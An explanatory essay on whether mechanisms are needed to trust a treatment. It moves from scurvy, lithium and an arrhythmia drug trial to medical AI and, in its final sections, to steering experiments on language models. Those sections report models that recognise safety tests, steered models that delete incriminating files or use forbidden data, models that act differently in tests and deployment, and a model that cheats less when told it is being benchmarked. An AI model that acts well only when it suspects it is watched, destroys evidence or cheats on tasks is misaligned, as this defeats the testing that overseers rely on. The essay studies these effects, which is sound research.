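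Lind later treated patients with heated concentrate. He never compared it with fresh fruit, and Varga says that he eventually returned to bloodletting. Captain James Cook did not think highly of the concentrate, and the naval physician Gilbert Blane was certain that it was inferior to fresh fruit. Ulrich Tröhler's history for the James Lind Library (2003) adds that John Pringle, the president of the Royal Society, suspected that the juice had lost some of its "aerial" parts during evaporation and proposed further trials. Pringle was right to suspect the evaporation, though the juice had lost something else.

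### How the navy adopted the cure and then lost it

In 1754, a year after Lind published his results, the navy's medical board rejected a proposal to supply sailors with fruit juice. Tröhler thinks the board's reluctance was reasonable at first. People were sending the board many suggestions, lemon juice was an old remedy, and Lind had recommended it alongside other foods he had not tested. When Hughes prepared or bought some of these foods, the bottled gooseberries and pickled onions contained no measurable vitamin C, and the cider had only a trace.

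Malt wort, an infusion of malted grain, was cheap and easy to store, and it fit the theory that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction. Cook carried it on his voyage of 1772 to 1775, during which only four of his 118 men died, none of them from scurvy, and he recommended it when he returned. Tröhler attributes the low death toll to Cook's leadership and the fresh vegetables he obtained along the way. Cook had taken many precautions at once and had no comparison group, so he could not tell from the results which precaution had worked.

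Blane eventually won the argument for lemons. By one account, a fleet sailed to Madras on his advice in 1793 with plenty of lemon juice, preserved with alcohol instead of heat, and arrived free of scurvy after nineteen weeks without calling at a port. The Admiralty approved a much larger issue of lemon juice in 1795. In 1799 it ordered all ships on foreign service to serve the juice, and Idle Words (2010) gives the ration as one ounce a day after two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and two during the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars.

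Lemon juice may not fully explain this, because the navy improved its food and made other health reforms at the same time, as Harrison points out in *Scurvy on sea and land*. Even so, the navy made enormous progress against a deadly disease while knowing only that an intervention worked.

The navy did not know how narrow its margin was. At the concentration Hughes gives for fresh lemons, an ounce of juice contains about 13 milligrams of vitamin C, not far above the 5 to 10 that a sailor needs. If the juice had been a third as strong, the same ration would have been too small. Later in the nineteenth century the navy switched from lemons to limes, which contain less vitamin C, and contact with copper could destroy much of the vitamin in the juice. According to Neatorama's *The Lost Cure for Scurvy* (2010), George Nares discovered on his 1875 Arctic expedition that the remedy no longer worked.

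The evidence now seemed contradictory. Explorers who ate fresh meat could stay healthy without citrus, while others fell ill despite drinking lime juice. The correct explanation would have been hard to guess. *Rediscovering the cure for scurvy* quotes Maciej Ceglowski, who writes that to someone who had never heard of vitamins, a substance present in fresh limes and bear kidneys but missing from juice prepared in a copper vessel "begins to sound pretty contrived". So people had some reason to lose confidence in the cure. Scurvy later disrupted Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to the South Pole in 1911.

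In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, Boge and Mosig (2024) argue that unanswered questions undermined trust in the remedy. Nobody could explain why boiling or copper ruined lemon juice, why lemons worked better than limes, or why guinea pigs got scurvy and rats did not.

### Vitamin C and collagen

Early in the twentieth century, the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were trying to reproduce a different disease, ship beriberi. They fed guinea pigs grain, and the animals developed something very like scurvy. The choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs are among the few mammals that cannot make their own vitamin C. The same experiment on rats would not have produced scurvy.

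Holst and Frølich then found that apples, cabbage, potatoes and lemon juice reversed the symptoms. Lind had added fruit to the diet of people who were already ill, but Holst and Frølich had also produced the disease by withholding fresh food. They proposed that all these foods contained some special substance. This was the beginning of an explanation. They could say why sailors living on biscuit fell ill and why such different foods cured them, but not what the substance was.

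About two decades later, Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a molecule he called hexuronic acid. He and Joseph Svirbely fed boiled food to one group of guinea pigs and food with the acid added to another. Only the first group developed scurvy. They renamed the molecule ascorbic acid, and it later became known as vitamin C.

Once researchers had identified the vitamin, they could answer the questions that Boge and Mosig list. Heat destroys the vitamin, copper speeds up its breakdown, limes contain less of it than lemons, and rats make their own. Doctors could also measure a dose in milligrams, which gave them much of the specificity that Lind lacked.

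They could also state the cure in a more stable form. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) describes two ways to make a causal claim more stable, which are to make it cover more cases and to name a condition it depends on. Doctors do the second when they specify that low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, since the high-density kind is largely harmless. "Vitamin C cures scurvy" is better than "citrus cures scurvy" in both ways, because it covers fresh meat and excludes juice that has lost its vitamin C.

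By this point researchers understood why citrus worked and why it had sometimes failed. They still could not explain why lacking one substance should damage the gums, skin and bones, or whether some of these symptoms caused the others. All three tissues contain a lot of *collagen*, a protein that gives them their strength. As a cell makes collagen, two enzymes attach small chemical groups to it that help hold its strands together. These enzymes need vitamin C to work properly, so without it the collagen is defective and the gums, skin and bones all weaken.

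This also explains some much older observations. The medical article *Scurvy* quotes the writer Bernardin de St Pierre, who slightly cut the end of his finger at sea in 1768. Within three weeks the wound had consumed the finger and spread to his hand, and it healed several days after he landed. A healing wound needs new collagen, which his body could not make properly without vitamin C. A doctor who understands the mechanism can also answer what-if questions about people who have never been to sea. For example, someone born with a defect in one of the two enzymes might have weak tissues despite eating plenty of fruit.

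Varga regards the discovery of this mechanism as a large step towards objectual understanding. Researchers could now see how the diet, symptoms and treatment were connected.

### Whether understanding a disease requires a mechanism

Varga argues from this history that nobody has objectual understanding of a disease without grasping a mechanistic explanation of it. The claim is about medicine, and it does not say that grasping such an explanation is sufficient for understanding. Varga also does not insist that doctors need a mechanism to establish that a treatment works. Someone may know that paracetamol relieves headaches, and use it successfully, without understanding headaches.

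Varga (2024), in *Scientific understanding in biomedical research*, admits that a single case does not support the conclusion very well, but replies that scurvy is often treated as a typical disease and that it is hard to think of doctors in ordinary medicine who understand a condition without any grasp of its mechanism. He adds the case of tuberculosis. In the 1860s Jean-Antoine Villemin injected rabbits with fluid from the lungs of people who had died of tuberculosis, and most of the rabbits developed the disease. He always used the same amount, so he could not say how the dose affected the illness. He also could not rule out that the injection itself did some of the damage. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes the disease and found that larger doses produced more of the characteristic lumps in the tissue. Twentieth-century researchers worked out the mechanism, in which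 immune cells swallow the bacteria but often fail to kill them, and the bacteria multiply inside until the cells burst.

Researchers eventually explained both diseases by a mechanism, so neither could have been a counterexample. Varga also relies on the judgement that it would be odd to say Lind understood scurvy or Villemin understood tuberculosis. Most people would agree, but perhaps partly because they know what researchers found later. A better test would be a condition that doctors seem to understand without knowing its mechanism. Varga suggests looking at mental disorders, whose mechanisms have proved hard to find. Some of the drugs that treat them, such as lithium, also work by unknown means.

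Another difficulty is that a mechanism may just be a longer series of causal facts. Woodward holds that learning a mechanism means learning in finer detail what depends on what. If so, a modern biochemist knows more of the links than Lind did, and Varga needs to say how many are enough. The tuberculosis paper does not give a number. It says that researchers crossed a threshold of objectual understanding once they had the mechanism, but that this did not end the investigation, because many questions about the disease remain. That weakens the earlier suggestion that objectual understanding closes an inquiry, unless Varga means only full understanding, which perhaps nobody will ever reach.

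The heated juice story also supports the thesis less well than it first appears to. Varga blames Lind's failure on his ignorance of the mechanism, but Lind could have discovered the problem by giving heated juice to one group of patients and fresh juice to another. He knew better than almost anyone how to run such a trial. The navy could likewise have compared limes with lemons before changing its supplier.

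Varga's best reply is that Lind had no reason to choose that comparison over dozens of others. The juice's age, its bottle or the variety of orange might have weakened it, and he could not test everything. His theory also gave him no reason to suspect the heat. Hughes agrees that Lind would probably not have trusted his extract if he had known that scurvy was a deficiency disease and that heat destroyed the missing substance.

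But knowing which substance cured scurvy, and what destroyed it, would have been enough to save the remedy without knowing anything about collagen. The same is true of all the questions that Boge and Mosig list. If the navy only wanted to keep its sailors free of scurvy, it could have stopped at vitamin C, or even at lemon juice, as long as it ran a new trial whenever it changed the recipe. A doctor who wanted to know why Bernardin de St Pierre's finger would not heal also had to understand collagen.

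## Drugs with unknown mechanisms, and a good mechanism that misled

Doctors prescribe lithium without an accepted explanation of why it works, much as naval surgeons once gave sailors lemon juice. People with bipolar disorder take lithium salts to prevent or shorten episodes of mania and depression. Doctors have used them for about seventy-five years, and trials show that they help.

Heart specialists in the 1980s, by contrast, had a convincing explanation of how certain drugs would save people who had survived a heart attack. But when researchers tested the drugs properly, patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those who did not.

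### How doctors learned to use lithium

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium had helped about a dozen patients with mania. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, suggests that one could call the discovery "a comedy of errors". Cade was working from a false theory about uric acid. He had also injected rodents with lithium and concluded that it sedated them, but such injections cause painful ulcers, which would make any animal move less.

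Nobody knew at first how much lithium was safe. Cardiologists recommended lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to heart patients who had to avoid table salt, and some of the patients died of lithium poisoning. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou made the drug usable by measuring its concentration in the blood and keeping it within a narrow range he had established by experiment. According to the label approved by the FDA, the US drug regulator, lithium becomes toxic at 1.5 milliequivalents per litre, close to the concentrations patients need, and above 3 it can cause seizures, coma and permanent brain damage.

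Blood tests let doctors control the dose of lithium finely, which Lind could never do with citrus. They did this without knowing what lithium does in the brain, so doctors can achieve what Woodward calls specificity without knowing a drug's mechanism.

The same label describes a trial in 81 patients aged 7 to 17 with mania. Over eight weeks, those on lithium improved by an average of 12.9 points on a severity scale, from a starting score of about 30, and those on a placebo improved by 7.3. The benefit could be much smaller than these averages suggest, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 10.5 points. In a second stage, 31 patients who were stable on lithium either stayed on it or switched to a placebo. Of the 14 who switched, 11 dropped out, compared with 7 of the 17 who stayed on it.

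Researchers disagree more about how lithium compares with other drugs. In the BALANCE trial, 41 per cent of patients on lithium had no further episodes, against 31 per cent of those on valproate, an epilepsy drug. Belmaker thinks this difference is too small to be decisive, and points to a year-long trial in which valproate did better and lithium was no better than a placebo on most measures. A 2026 review, *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, nevertheless calls lithium the most effective drug for preventing relapse and suicide. Both sides accept that lithium works. More trials could settle whether it works better than the alternatives, even if nobody discovers its mechanism.

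### Theories of how lithium works

The most influential theory is that lithium works by depleting inositol, which nerve cells use to pass on signals. At the concentrations found in patients' blood, lithium blocks an enzyme that cells need to recycle inositol. The most active cells would run short first, which would explain how lithium could calm overactive parts of the brain without disturbing the rest.

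If this were right, another drug that blocked the same enzyme should have similar effects. Belmaker's laboratory tried one called ebselen, which lowers inositol in the brain, and found that it did not reproduce lithium's effects in important behavioural tests. The theory also implies that extra inositol is an antidote to lithium poisoning, but it is not.

Another candidate is GSK-3, an enzyme involved in metabolism, gene activity and cell death. Valproate inhibits it too, so for a while it seemed the two drugs might work the same way. But lithium directly inhibits GSK-3 at a concentration of about 2.1 millimoles per litre, give or take 0.6. A millimole of lithium is one milliequivalent, so that whole range is at or above the level at which the drug becomes toxic. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder* still counts GSK-3 among lithium's key mechanisms, partly because lithium may also inhibit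 it indirectly, which Belmaker's point about concentration doesn't rule out.

*The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) adds newer candidates, including effects on the immune system, biological rhythms and mitochondria. Belmaker is wary of such lists. He observes that in each period, researchers have found that lithium affects whatever they had recently become able to study, from receptors in the 1970s to gene expression in the late 1990s. Lithium may really act on all these things, since it works at far higher concentrations than most drugs. Bipolar disorder may also be several conditions with similar symptoms, in which case lithium could help different patients for different reasons.

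Because no one knows how lithium works, doctors have no laboratory test that predicts which patients will respond. Chemists who want to design a safer version don't know which of lithium's many effects they need to keep.

### How many drugs lack an explanation

The number of drugs with unknown mechanisms depends on what counts as an explanation. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier estimates that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known *target* (the molecule a drug acts on, usually a protein) and that up to 18 per cent have no well-defined mechanism. The team set out to find the missing targets. A database of 1,382 approved drugs listed no target for 127. The team set aside 49 of these, many of which were diagnostic agents or drugs for use on the skin. For the other 78, they used software that predicts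 a drug's target from its chemical resemblance to substances with known targets, and then searched the literature.

To the team's surprise, most of these targets had already been published. After the search and a database update, only 13 FDA-approved drugs, about 1 per cent, had no plausible target.

Knowing a drug's target, the protein it binds to, doesn't explain why the patient gets better, and the accepted target may be wrong. Reference works listed two kinds of receptor as the targets of benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, but when Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested the drug, it had almost no effect on either.

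Regulators still approve some drugs whose mechanisms are unclear. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) judged the mechanism unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs (8 per cent) that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 of the 424 (3 per cent) that the European Medicines Agency approved over the same period. They take the difference as a sign that the FDA tolerates more uncertainty. It may also reflect which drugs companies submit to each agency, since only the FDA had approved 32 of the 49.

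Neither figure would be possible if regulators required a known mechanism. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* confirms that the FDA doesn't require one if a drug is safe and has some efficacy, and gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example of one whose mechanism is still unclear. Federal rules in the eCFR instead require substantial evidence that a drug does what its label claims. For older drugs, they also require manufacturers to state on the label if the mechanism is unknown.

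### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system and cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes the philosopher Jeremy Howick's summary of why these beats worried doctors. In an extra beat, the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood. Worse, extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills within minutes. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that these drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

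The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed entered the main part of the trial, where investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

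In April 1989 the trial's safety board found far more deaths in the interim results among patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the investigators stopped giving them. Journal Watch (1991) reported the following final totals after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
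| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 per cent of those on the placebo. That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

Doctors could hardly have noticed this from their own practice. Among 30 such patients, on average one would have died in ten months without the drugs and two or three with them, and a cardiologist could easily have put the difference down to bad luck or very sick patients. Doctors would have seen the extra beats disappear, and they had no milder sign of trouble to notice, because patients on the drugs had no more fainting or non-fatal heart attacks than the others.

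An earlier and much smaller trial shows how persuasive that could be. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Six weeks later, among the patients the researchers could still examine, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. But 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 on the placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia and pointed out that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

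### Which part of the understanding was wrong

The cardiologists reasoned that the drugs would suppress the extra beats and that suppressing them would prevent deaths. They were right that the drugs suppressed the beats, which the investigators had checked in every patient before the main trial began, but wrong to infer that a drug that did this would make patients safer.

The trial doesn't show whether extra beats cause deaths. They might be like the barometer's needle, a sign of a badly damaged heart that does no harm itself. Or they might be dangerous, but the drugs did even more damage in some other way. Random assignment was a good intervention on whether patients took a drug, but taking the drug was a poor intervention on the extra beats by Woodward's conditions, because the drug could affect survival other than through its effect on the beats.

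The investigators did not know what that route was when they published their results. Encainide and flecainide block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains, and this slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarred heart muscle and a poor blood supply. A common explanation is that a slowed signal can circle around damaged tissue and set off the kind of arrhythmia the drugs were supposed to prevent.

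So the cardiologists were like the researcher who could explain the review network's third unit but had not looked at the ratings. What they knew was mostly true, but it left out something that affected the outcome.

Howick uses the trial to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman replies that the standard story ignores the drug companies, whose financial interests badly distorted the evidence. He concludes that the case doesn't justify ranking one kind of evidence above the other. Holman may be right about the ranking, but his point gives doctors another reason to want a trial that counts deaths. A mechanism alone is even less trustworthy if a company can profit from making an incomplete one look convincing.

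Later events support the value of knowing mechanisms more than Howick's reading suggests. Doctors stopped giving flecainide to people with many other heart conditions that the trial had not covered, including thickened heart muscle. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went well beyond the evidence. Cardiologists could run a separate trial for each condition, but a good account of how the drug kills would help them decide which patients it might endanger.

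### Whether medical AI needs an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London used cases like these in 2019 to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. He says people expect experts to justify their advice because they are thinking of fields like structural engineering, where an engineer can explain why a bridge will stand. Medicine is rarely like that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing how it works.

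London adds that trusting explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, because their theory implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He thinks people should rely on careful tests when they understand a system as poorly as they understand the body. The same goes for a neural network that makes diagnoses. If it is more accurate than a simpler, more transparent model, choosing the simpler one means missing diagnoses.

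London's position is demanding. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which researchers have validated it. He also wants tests on data from varied settings, trials that compare the system with ordinary care and measure outcomes patients care about, and regular checks after a hospital starts using it.

London's hardest case is a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. London replies that the network was right about the risk under existing care, and that the error would be using it for a different decision nobody had tested.

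That is true, but testing the network on past records would not have revealed the danger, because its predictions about asthma matched those records. A trial that used the network to decide who went home would have revealed it only by harming patients. Someone who could see how asthma affected the network's predictions could find the problem before anyone was hurt. London shows that an explanation cannot replace a trial, but an explanation can still help to decide which trials are safe to run.

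Berman Chan, another philosopher, replied in 2023 that lithium is a poor comparison. A doctor who prescribes it doesn't know why it works, but she does know why she is prescribing it to this patient. She can point to his unstable moods, the drug's success rate in trials, and the fact that those trials included people his age. If an opaque AI system recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Chan thinks she then cannot advise him properly or help him make an informed choice. He would allow her to use the system when she can confirm its advice independently, or when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

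Chan is right that these are different kinds of ignorance. But suppose researchers had run a randomised trial of the AI system, and patients whose doctors followed its advice had lived longer. The doctor could then tell her patient who took part and how they fared, which is much of what she can tell him about lithium. The comparison would still be imperfect, because everyone given lithium in a trial takes the same substance, whereas an AI system may recommend something different to each patient. The average outcome could be good even if the system gave a few patients terrible advice.

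### Evidence of a mechanism without its details

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism by which it does so. This is the *Russo-Williamson thesis*. They reasoned that each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things may be correlated because both result from a third, and a plausible mechanism may have no overall effect because another one cancels it out.

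The arrhythmia drugs fit Russo and Williamson's thesis well. Doctors had a mechanism and evidence that the drugs affected heartbeats, but no good evidence that they affected survival. Under the thesis, the benefit was still unproven.

Lithium seems to count against the thesis. If the thesis demanded a detailed mechanism, psychiatrists would have to say nobody has shown that lithium works, which is hard to believe. Critics such as Howick object that a good randomised trial can establish a causal claim by itself, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ in some other important way.

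Defenders can answer that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Lithium enters the brain and affects many processes there, so it could plausibly influence mood. Some defenders add that a well-run trial is itself evidence of a mechanism, since the treatment must be producing its effect somehow. This reply saves the thesis but makes it nearly indistinguishable from the objection.

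Mechanisms help researchers judge how likely a treatment is to work before anyone tests it. Suppose a trial detects 80 per cent of the treatments that work and wrongly passes 5 per cent of those that don't. Researchers test 1,000 treatments with plausible mechanisms, of which 100 work. The trials pass 80 good treatments and 45 useless ones, so a treatment that passes has a 64 per cent chance of working. If only 1 in 1,000 works, because the proposed mechanisms conflict with most of what is known about the body, a treatment that passes has less than a 2 per cent chance of working.

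| Share of treatments that work | Chance of working after one successful trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% |

So a treatment with a plausible mechanism needs fewer trials, and enough independent trials can make up for the lack of a plausible mechanism. Either way, no one needs to know exactly how the treatment works.

### What a trial needs before researchers can stop

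A trial can justify stopping without a mechanism only if it measures the outcome people care about, but regulators sometimes accept a substitute. Lau and Seifert describe how the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021 because it removed deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain, although its makers had ended both main trials early when the drug seemed unlikely to succeed. European regulators refused to approve it, partly because they saw too little evidence that removing amyloid helped patients. The FDA required further trials to confirm a benefit, but in the meantime doctors were again relying on an unproven link between what they could measure and the outcome they wanted.

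The trial also needs a randomly chosen comparison group and enough patients to reveal the harms that matter. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 755 patients, that is about 1 in 250. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a case. When a rare harm would be catastrophic, a trial large enough to detect it may be impractical, and understanding the mechanism may be the only feasible way to look for it.

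Trial results apply to people like those in the trial who take the same treatment in the same way. Doctors who treat other kinds of patients, or use the treatment differently, need a new trial or some reason to expect the same result. They also need to keep monitoring for harm, as they do with blood tests for lithium. This is harder with AI models, because trial results transfer less well to them.

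Lithium meets these conditions well enough for doctors to keep prescribing it without knowing how it works. Belmaker would also shift research from lithium's mechanism, the study of which has produced no new treatments in decades, to comparing drugs and predicting which patients will respond. That is sensible if the aim is to choose among existing drugs, but a chemist who wants to keep lithium's benefits without its toxicity still has to find out which of its effects those benefits depend on.

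## Changes to language models that work without a settled explanation

In September 2025 Anthropic changed how its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in safety tests, using an intervention it could not fully explain. Psychiatrists also prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, but they want the drug's effect for its own sake. Anthropic's researchers were using the intervention to find out whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, so it matters a great deal how the intervention works.

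### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing a model, developers test it in *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's private techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan will soon find the evidence, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent.

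The perfect score was hard to trust, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios that it seemed to be in a test, and it might have behaved differently otherwise. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, found low rates of deception but could not rule out that test recognition partly explained them. Excluding every case in which the model mentioned a test would solve the problem only if the model never recognised a test without mentioning it.

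To look for silent recognition, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early stage of training with the finished model. Several of the features that grew most on the tests of misbehaviour were related to fake or fictional material. One of them responded to false statements and made words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely in the output. This suggested that the model increasingly registered the scenarios as artificial, but it didn't show that the model's good behaviour depended on this. The features might have had no effect on behaviour, just as the review network's fourth unit has no effect on the label, so the researchers had to intervene to find out.

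### How Anthropic built the steering vectors

The simplest vectors came from pairs of short prompts. The researchers gave the model "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded its activations at the last token of each (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and subtracted one set from the other:

v = a(fictional) − a(real)

Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels out, which leaves a direction that runs roughly from "real" to "fictional". While the model worked through a honeypot, the researchers then subtracted a multiple of this vector from its activations, h, at every token:

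h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. The same operation with a plus sign pushes a model towards treating its situation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the operation in both directions on models whose weights are public.

Anthropic built four vectors this way. The other three pairs contrasted a hypothetical situation with the current one, an AI in a simulated test with an AI in a conversation, and an announcement of a test with no announcement. The researchers also used ten features from the sparse autoencoder. Four had grown during training, and the other six had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream".

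They had no principled way to choose the strength α. A low value had no effect and a high one made the model write nonsense, so they adjusted it by trial and error and excluded garbled responses.

All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most left the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the most effective raised it to 8 or 9 per cent. Two other tests gave weaker results.

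| Test | How often the unsteered model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic tested whether any hard enough push would make the model misbehave by pushing along ten randomly chosen features, as strongly as along the features it had picked. The random features reduced talk of tests by less and never led to misbehaviour in about 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that general damage to the model doesn't explain the results. The evidence is weaker for the vectors made from contrasting prompts, because Anthropic did not adjust them to the same size. A tougher control would have used directions relevant to the scenarios but unrelated to testing, such as one for company email.

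The 8 per cent figure is also imprecise. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent, and luck probably inflated the figure a little because it was the highest result from fourteen vectors. Anthropic was reassured that no vector made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often than Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the difference between 8 or 9 per cent and 11 per cent is too small to show that. The sabotage test supports the claim much better, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved there more than 40 per cent of the time.

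### Whether steering revealed a tendency or created one

The steered model may have shown what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real situation that resembled a honeypot. Google DeepMind's interpretability team interpreted the result this way in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and used it to argue for practical work over complete explanations, but also warned that side effects of such interventions are hard to rule out. Alternatively, the vectors may have weakened something besides test recognition, such as the model's reluctance to do harm, in which case the steering itself would have caused the misbehaviour.

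The model's responses fit both readings. In the scenario with the incriminating files, steering made the model work through its routine tasks and then delete the files without comment. Models that misbehave unprompted usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that the steering had impaired its reasoning. In another scenario, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it wrote that using the data violated the policy, then used the data anyway. It could clearly still identify the rule, but the steering might have reduced the rule's effect on its behavior.

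In the scenario with the files, the unsteered model had not mentioned a test. Anthropic takes the change in its behaviour under steering as a sign that it had recognised a test without saying so. That may be right, but if the vector also affected the model's ethics directly, steering could have caused the same change in a model that did not suspect a test.

Anthropic considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. But the vector contains every difference between the activations that the two prompts produce, including differences that are not visible in the words. If a network has learned to be more careful in tests, the vector for "test" may include some of that carefulness.

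In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team. They looked for neurons whose activations differed most between sentences in which the model discussed being tested and its other sentences, then fixed each one at its average value for the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons nearly eliminated talk of tests. As they fixed more, the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

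They first checked whether the missing remarks could explain this, since a model's final answer depends partly on what it has already written. They selected questions on which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, whereas fixing as many random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 per cent.

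Next, they repeated the intervention but protected refusal. Earlier researchers had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and r is a vector of length one along the refusal direction, the protected version makes the change

Δ − (r · Δ)r

This removes the part of the change that lies along r and keeps the rest. Remarks about tests stayed rare, but some of the refusals returned. By this measure, 48 to 57 per cent of the fall in refusals came from the neurons' direct effect on the refusal direction. The loss of remarks about tests accounted for 4 to 10 per cent. Weaker silent recognition of tests could account for at most 39 to 47 per cent, since that share also includes any other internal changes.

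These percentages may not hold for Sonnet 4.5, a different model that Anthropic changed by a different method. But Feng and colleagues' result makes the overlap a serious possibility. When Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5, the most common failure was going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and a model with weakened refusal would do the same. Anthropic could test this by removing the refusal component from its own vectors and measuring how much of the 8 per cent remains.

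Some evidence does favour a hidden tendency. Anthropic ran an early version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each honeypot without steering it. Among the runs in which the model did not mention a test, the four features that had grown in training predicted slightly better than chance whether it would behave well, and steering cannot have caused this. But the researchers could not repeat the analysis on the finished model, because it mentioned tests in too many of its runs.

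Another approach is to steer a model whose real tendency is already known. Tim Hua and his collaborators trained models to act differently in tests and in deployment. According to Feng and colleagues, steering one of these models made it act more as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. So steering can uncover a hidden tendency when a model has one, but the experiment cannot show that Sonnet 4.5 has one.

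Suppressing test recognition does not always make models look worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing it in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open model, barely changed the model's measured bias towards keeping itself running, while strengthening it reduced the bias from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. Suppression probably had little effect because this model hardly ever mentioned tests to begin with.

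### Evidence from prompts and from real use

Researchers can also change what a model knows about its situation without editing its activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) tried this on Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest public model, in a task where it often cheated. Adding a line that described the environment as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment tested only one line in one task and took a couple of days, but it did not alter the model's internals, so damage from steering cannot explain the result.

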